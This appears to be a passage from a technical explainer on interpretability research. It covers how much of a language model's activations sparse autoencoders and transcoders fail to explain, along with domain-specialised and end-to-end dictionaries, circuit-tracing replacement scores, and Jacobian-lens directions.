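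The unpredictable part, which Engels and colleagues call nonlinear error, may be more informative. For a fixed number of active latents, it stayed roughly constant in the middle layers of both Gemma models as the dictionary grew. In other layers it fell somewhat. If the middle-layer pattern continued, wider dictionaries would keep reducing linear error but not nonlinear error.

They then compared the two parts, using a dictionary for which both were about equally large. An autoencoder trained on the linear part left 54 percent of its variance unexplained, while one trained on the nonlinear part left 59 percent. Latents from the linear part also scored about five percentage points higher on automated interpretability. Both differences are in the expected direction but small, and neither autoencoder explained half the variance in its input.

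Engels and colleagues kept the same dictionaries and recalculated the strengths with gradient pursuit, a greedy method related to matching pursuit. The total unexplained variance fell by 3 to 5 percent, but the nonlinear error stayed almost the same. Poor choice of strengths by the original encoder is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the nonlinear error, although wrong dictionary directions could still be responsible.

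To check their interpretation, they built artificial activations from an autoencoder's own reconstructions. They hid some latents and added known amounts of noise to either the activations or the reconstructions. Their estimates of the two kinds of noise correlated with the true amounts at 0.98 and 0.90. But a similar test with random feature directions did not work as expected, so the method depends on real features being arranged roughly like the latents the autoencoder has already found.

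### Dictionaries for one subject

If rare features make up much of the error, one remedy is to train a dictionary on text where they are common. *Decoding Dark Matter* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2024) took a general autoencoder for Gemma 2B, with 16,384 latents, and fine-tuned it on physics text. Astronomers looking for faint objects similarly take a long exposure of one small patch of sky.

A search of a general web collection, starting from only 9,200 tokens of physics papers, found 13.9 million tokens of related text. Searching by similarity of meaning worked better than matching keywords, especially in tests on physics questions in a different format. With the same number of active latents, the specialised autoencoder preserved the model's predictions on physics text better than one trained further on the whole web collection.

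Muhamed and colleagues also counted how many physics tokens appeared among the top ten words for at least one latent. The specialised dictionary covered considerably more of the rare tokens. This suggests better coverage of rare concepts, but a latent with a rare word in its top ten does not necessarily detect the corresponding concept.

A second change makes rare examples count for more during training. Instead of the average loss, Muhamed and colleagues minimise

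(1/t) × ln(average of exp(tL))

where L is the ordinary loss on one example and t is positive. Suppose four examples have losses of 1, 1, 1 and 5. In an ordinary average, each contributes a quarter of the training signal. With t = 1, the worst example contributes about 95 percent. This improved the coverage of rare concepts but made the latents less precise as tools for editing. It can also direct effort towards examples that are difficult for other reasons, such as noise.

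In a version of the test with professors and nurses, specialised dictionaries raised accuracy for the worst-served group by 12.5 percent. However, the researchers used balanced data to help choose which latents to remove, so this result does not show that the method can find an unknown bias. Specialisation also finds rare features only in subjects someone has thought to examine.

### Training on the output instead

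Reducing the error is worthwhile only if the missing part affects what the model does. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders to preserve the language model's predictions. An end-to-end autoencoder passes its reconstruction through the rest of the frozen model, and training minimises the difference between the resulting predictions and the original ones, together with a sparsity penalty.

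With this objective, the reconstruction could produce the right prediction by using the later layers in a way the original model does not. End-to-end dictionaries trained from different random seeds learned quite different latents, and they reproduced the activations of later layers poorly. Braun and colleagues therefore added a second version that must also reconstruct those later activations. The table compares three autoencoders for layer 6 of GPT-2 Small that harm predictions by similar amounts.

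| Training objective | Active latents per token | Latents in use | Increase in prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reconstruction | 69 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| End-to-end | 28 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| End-to-end with later layers | 37 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

At equal sparsity, both end-to-end versions increased the loss less than 45 percent as much as the ordinary autoencoder did. Their latents were at least as interpretable on average, but training took 2 to 3.5 times as long.

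An ordinary dictionary can use capacity on variation that hardly affects the output. In layer 10, the ordinary autoencoder had 593 latents in a cluster pointing away from the direction in which activations vary most, while the second end-to-end version had only 2. Activations along this direction are extremely large at the first token of a text, but their exact value hardly matters at later positions. When Braun and colleagues replaced the value at later positions with one from another text, the output distribution changed by only 0.01 in Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. Changing any of the next 29 highest-variance directions had a larger effect.

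Some of the unexplained variance in the end-to-end dictionaries is harmless. In layer 6, the first end-to-end version produced vectors only about a third as long as the originals at most positions, but later parts of the model rescale their inputs, which removes much of the effect of a wrong length.

End-to-end training can also lead to the opposite mistake, dropping a feature that matters. It weights a feature by its effect on predictions for the training text. If a feature affected behaviour only in a situation missing from that text, the dictionary could drop it without increasing the training loss. For a safety investigation, an ordinary dictionary that keeps some irrelevant directions could be the safer choice.

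The errors of ordinary dictionaries affect the model's output. When Engels and colleagues added either the linear or the nonlinear part of the error back to the reconstruction, the model regained performance roughly in proportion to that part's size. So neither part as a whole resembles the nearly irrelevant direction in GPT-2.

### Errors in traced circuits

Marks and colleagues' circuits included reconstruction errors as separate units alongside the latents. Anthropic's 2025 circuit-tracing work used a different kind of dictionary, the transcoder. A transcoder uses sparse latents to predict the output of one part of a layer from that part's input, rather than reconstructing a vector from itself, so its latents describe a step of the computation. In a cross-layer transcoder, a latent reads from one layer and can contribute to the outputs of all later layers.

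Two scores describe how much of a circuit these latents explain. The replacement score is the share of influence from input to output, weighted by strength, that travels along paths with no error term. The completeness score is calculated from single connections, and is the share of influence entering each part of the circuit that comes from known sources. Shi and colleagues report the results for an 18-layer model, with 10 million latents in each case.

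| Transcoder | Replacement score | Completeness score | Average path length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate for each layer | 0.37 | 0.78 | 3.7 |
| Cross-layer | 0.61 | 0.80 | 2.3 |

With the cross-layer transcoder, 39 percent of the influence still passed through at least one error. The share that avoided every error rose from 0.37 to 0.61, mostly because the paths were shorter, since the amount left unexplained at each step barely fell. If each step avoided the error terms with a probability equal to the completeness score, a path of 3.7 steps would avoid them with probability 0.78^3.7 = 0.40, and a path of 2.3 steps with probability 0.80^2.3 = 0.60. These rough estimates are close to the reported scores.

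Shorter paths are an advantage if they match how the model computes, because one cross-layer latent can replace a chain of latents that pass on the same information. A high score does not establish that they match, since the transcoder could skip steps that the model takes. In a related study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers judged that their circuits gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

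### A small component with a large effect

An error that is small and has little average effect can still contain a small component that matters a great deal. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 study of Anthropic's Claude models, identifies directions by their effect on the output instead of by their variance. Its method, the Jacobian lens, calculates how a tiny change to an activation vector would change the model's scores for present and future words. Averaging these effects over a thousand prompts gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary.

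The researchers obtained a vector for each concept by recording the model's activation after a request to talk about the concept and subtracting the average activation for 100 other concepts. They then approximated this vector with a sparse, non-negative combination of 16 Jacobian-lens directions. The combination typically accounted for only 6 to 7 percent of the concept vector's variance.

To compare this component with the remainder, they asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Before it answered, they swapped the representation of its choice for that of another item, such as rugby for soccer. The new item was among the model's five most likely answers in 59 percent of trials when they swapped the small components, 5 percent when they swapped the remainders, and 88 percent when they used the pure Jacobian-lens directions.

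This is a large difference, but the experiment scaled all the changes to the same length. A component with 6.5 percent of the variance has about a quarter of the concept vector's length, while the remainder has about 97 percent. Scaling therefore made the small component almost four times as large relative to the remainder as it normally is. The comparison shows that the small component's direction is much more effective at equal length, but it doesn't show which would have the larger effect at its natural size.

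Another test gives more direct evidence that the component matters. The researchers exchanged the remainders again but held the relevant Jacobian-lens readings at their original values in every layer, and the remainders then had no effect on the answer. Their small influence had apparently depended on later layers converting them into the other component. However, the method had an advantage on this task, because the lens selects directions by their effect on words and the test measured which word the model produced.

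*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) uses a two-dimensional example to show that a direction can strongly affect the output while containing very little of the variance. Activity along the first direction always changes the output in the same way. Activity along the second has an equally strong effect in each context, but its sign depends on the context, so the effects cancel in the average and the lens misses this direction. The lens finds only the first direction. If the variances along the two directions are 0.07 and 1, the first contains 0.07/1.07, or 6.5 percent, of the total, and this share can be made arbitrarily small.

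The 6 to 7 percent figure applies to concept vectors, not to the error of a sparse autoencoder, and a dictionary may reconstruct this small component well. The Claude study found that a small fraction of autoencoder latents point along combinations of Jacobian-lens directions. This does not show how much of the component a given dictionary omits, as Shi and colleagues note. Researchers could find out by adding only the Jacobian-lens part of e back to the reconstruction and measuring how much of the model's performance returns.
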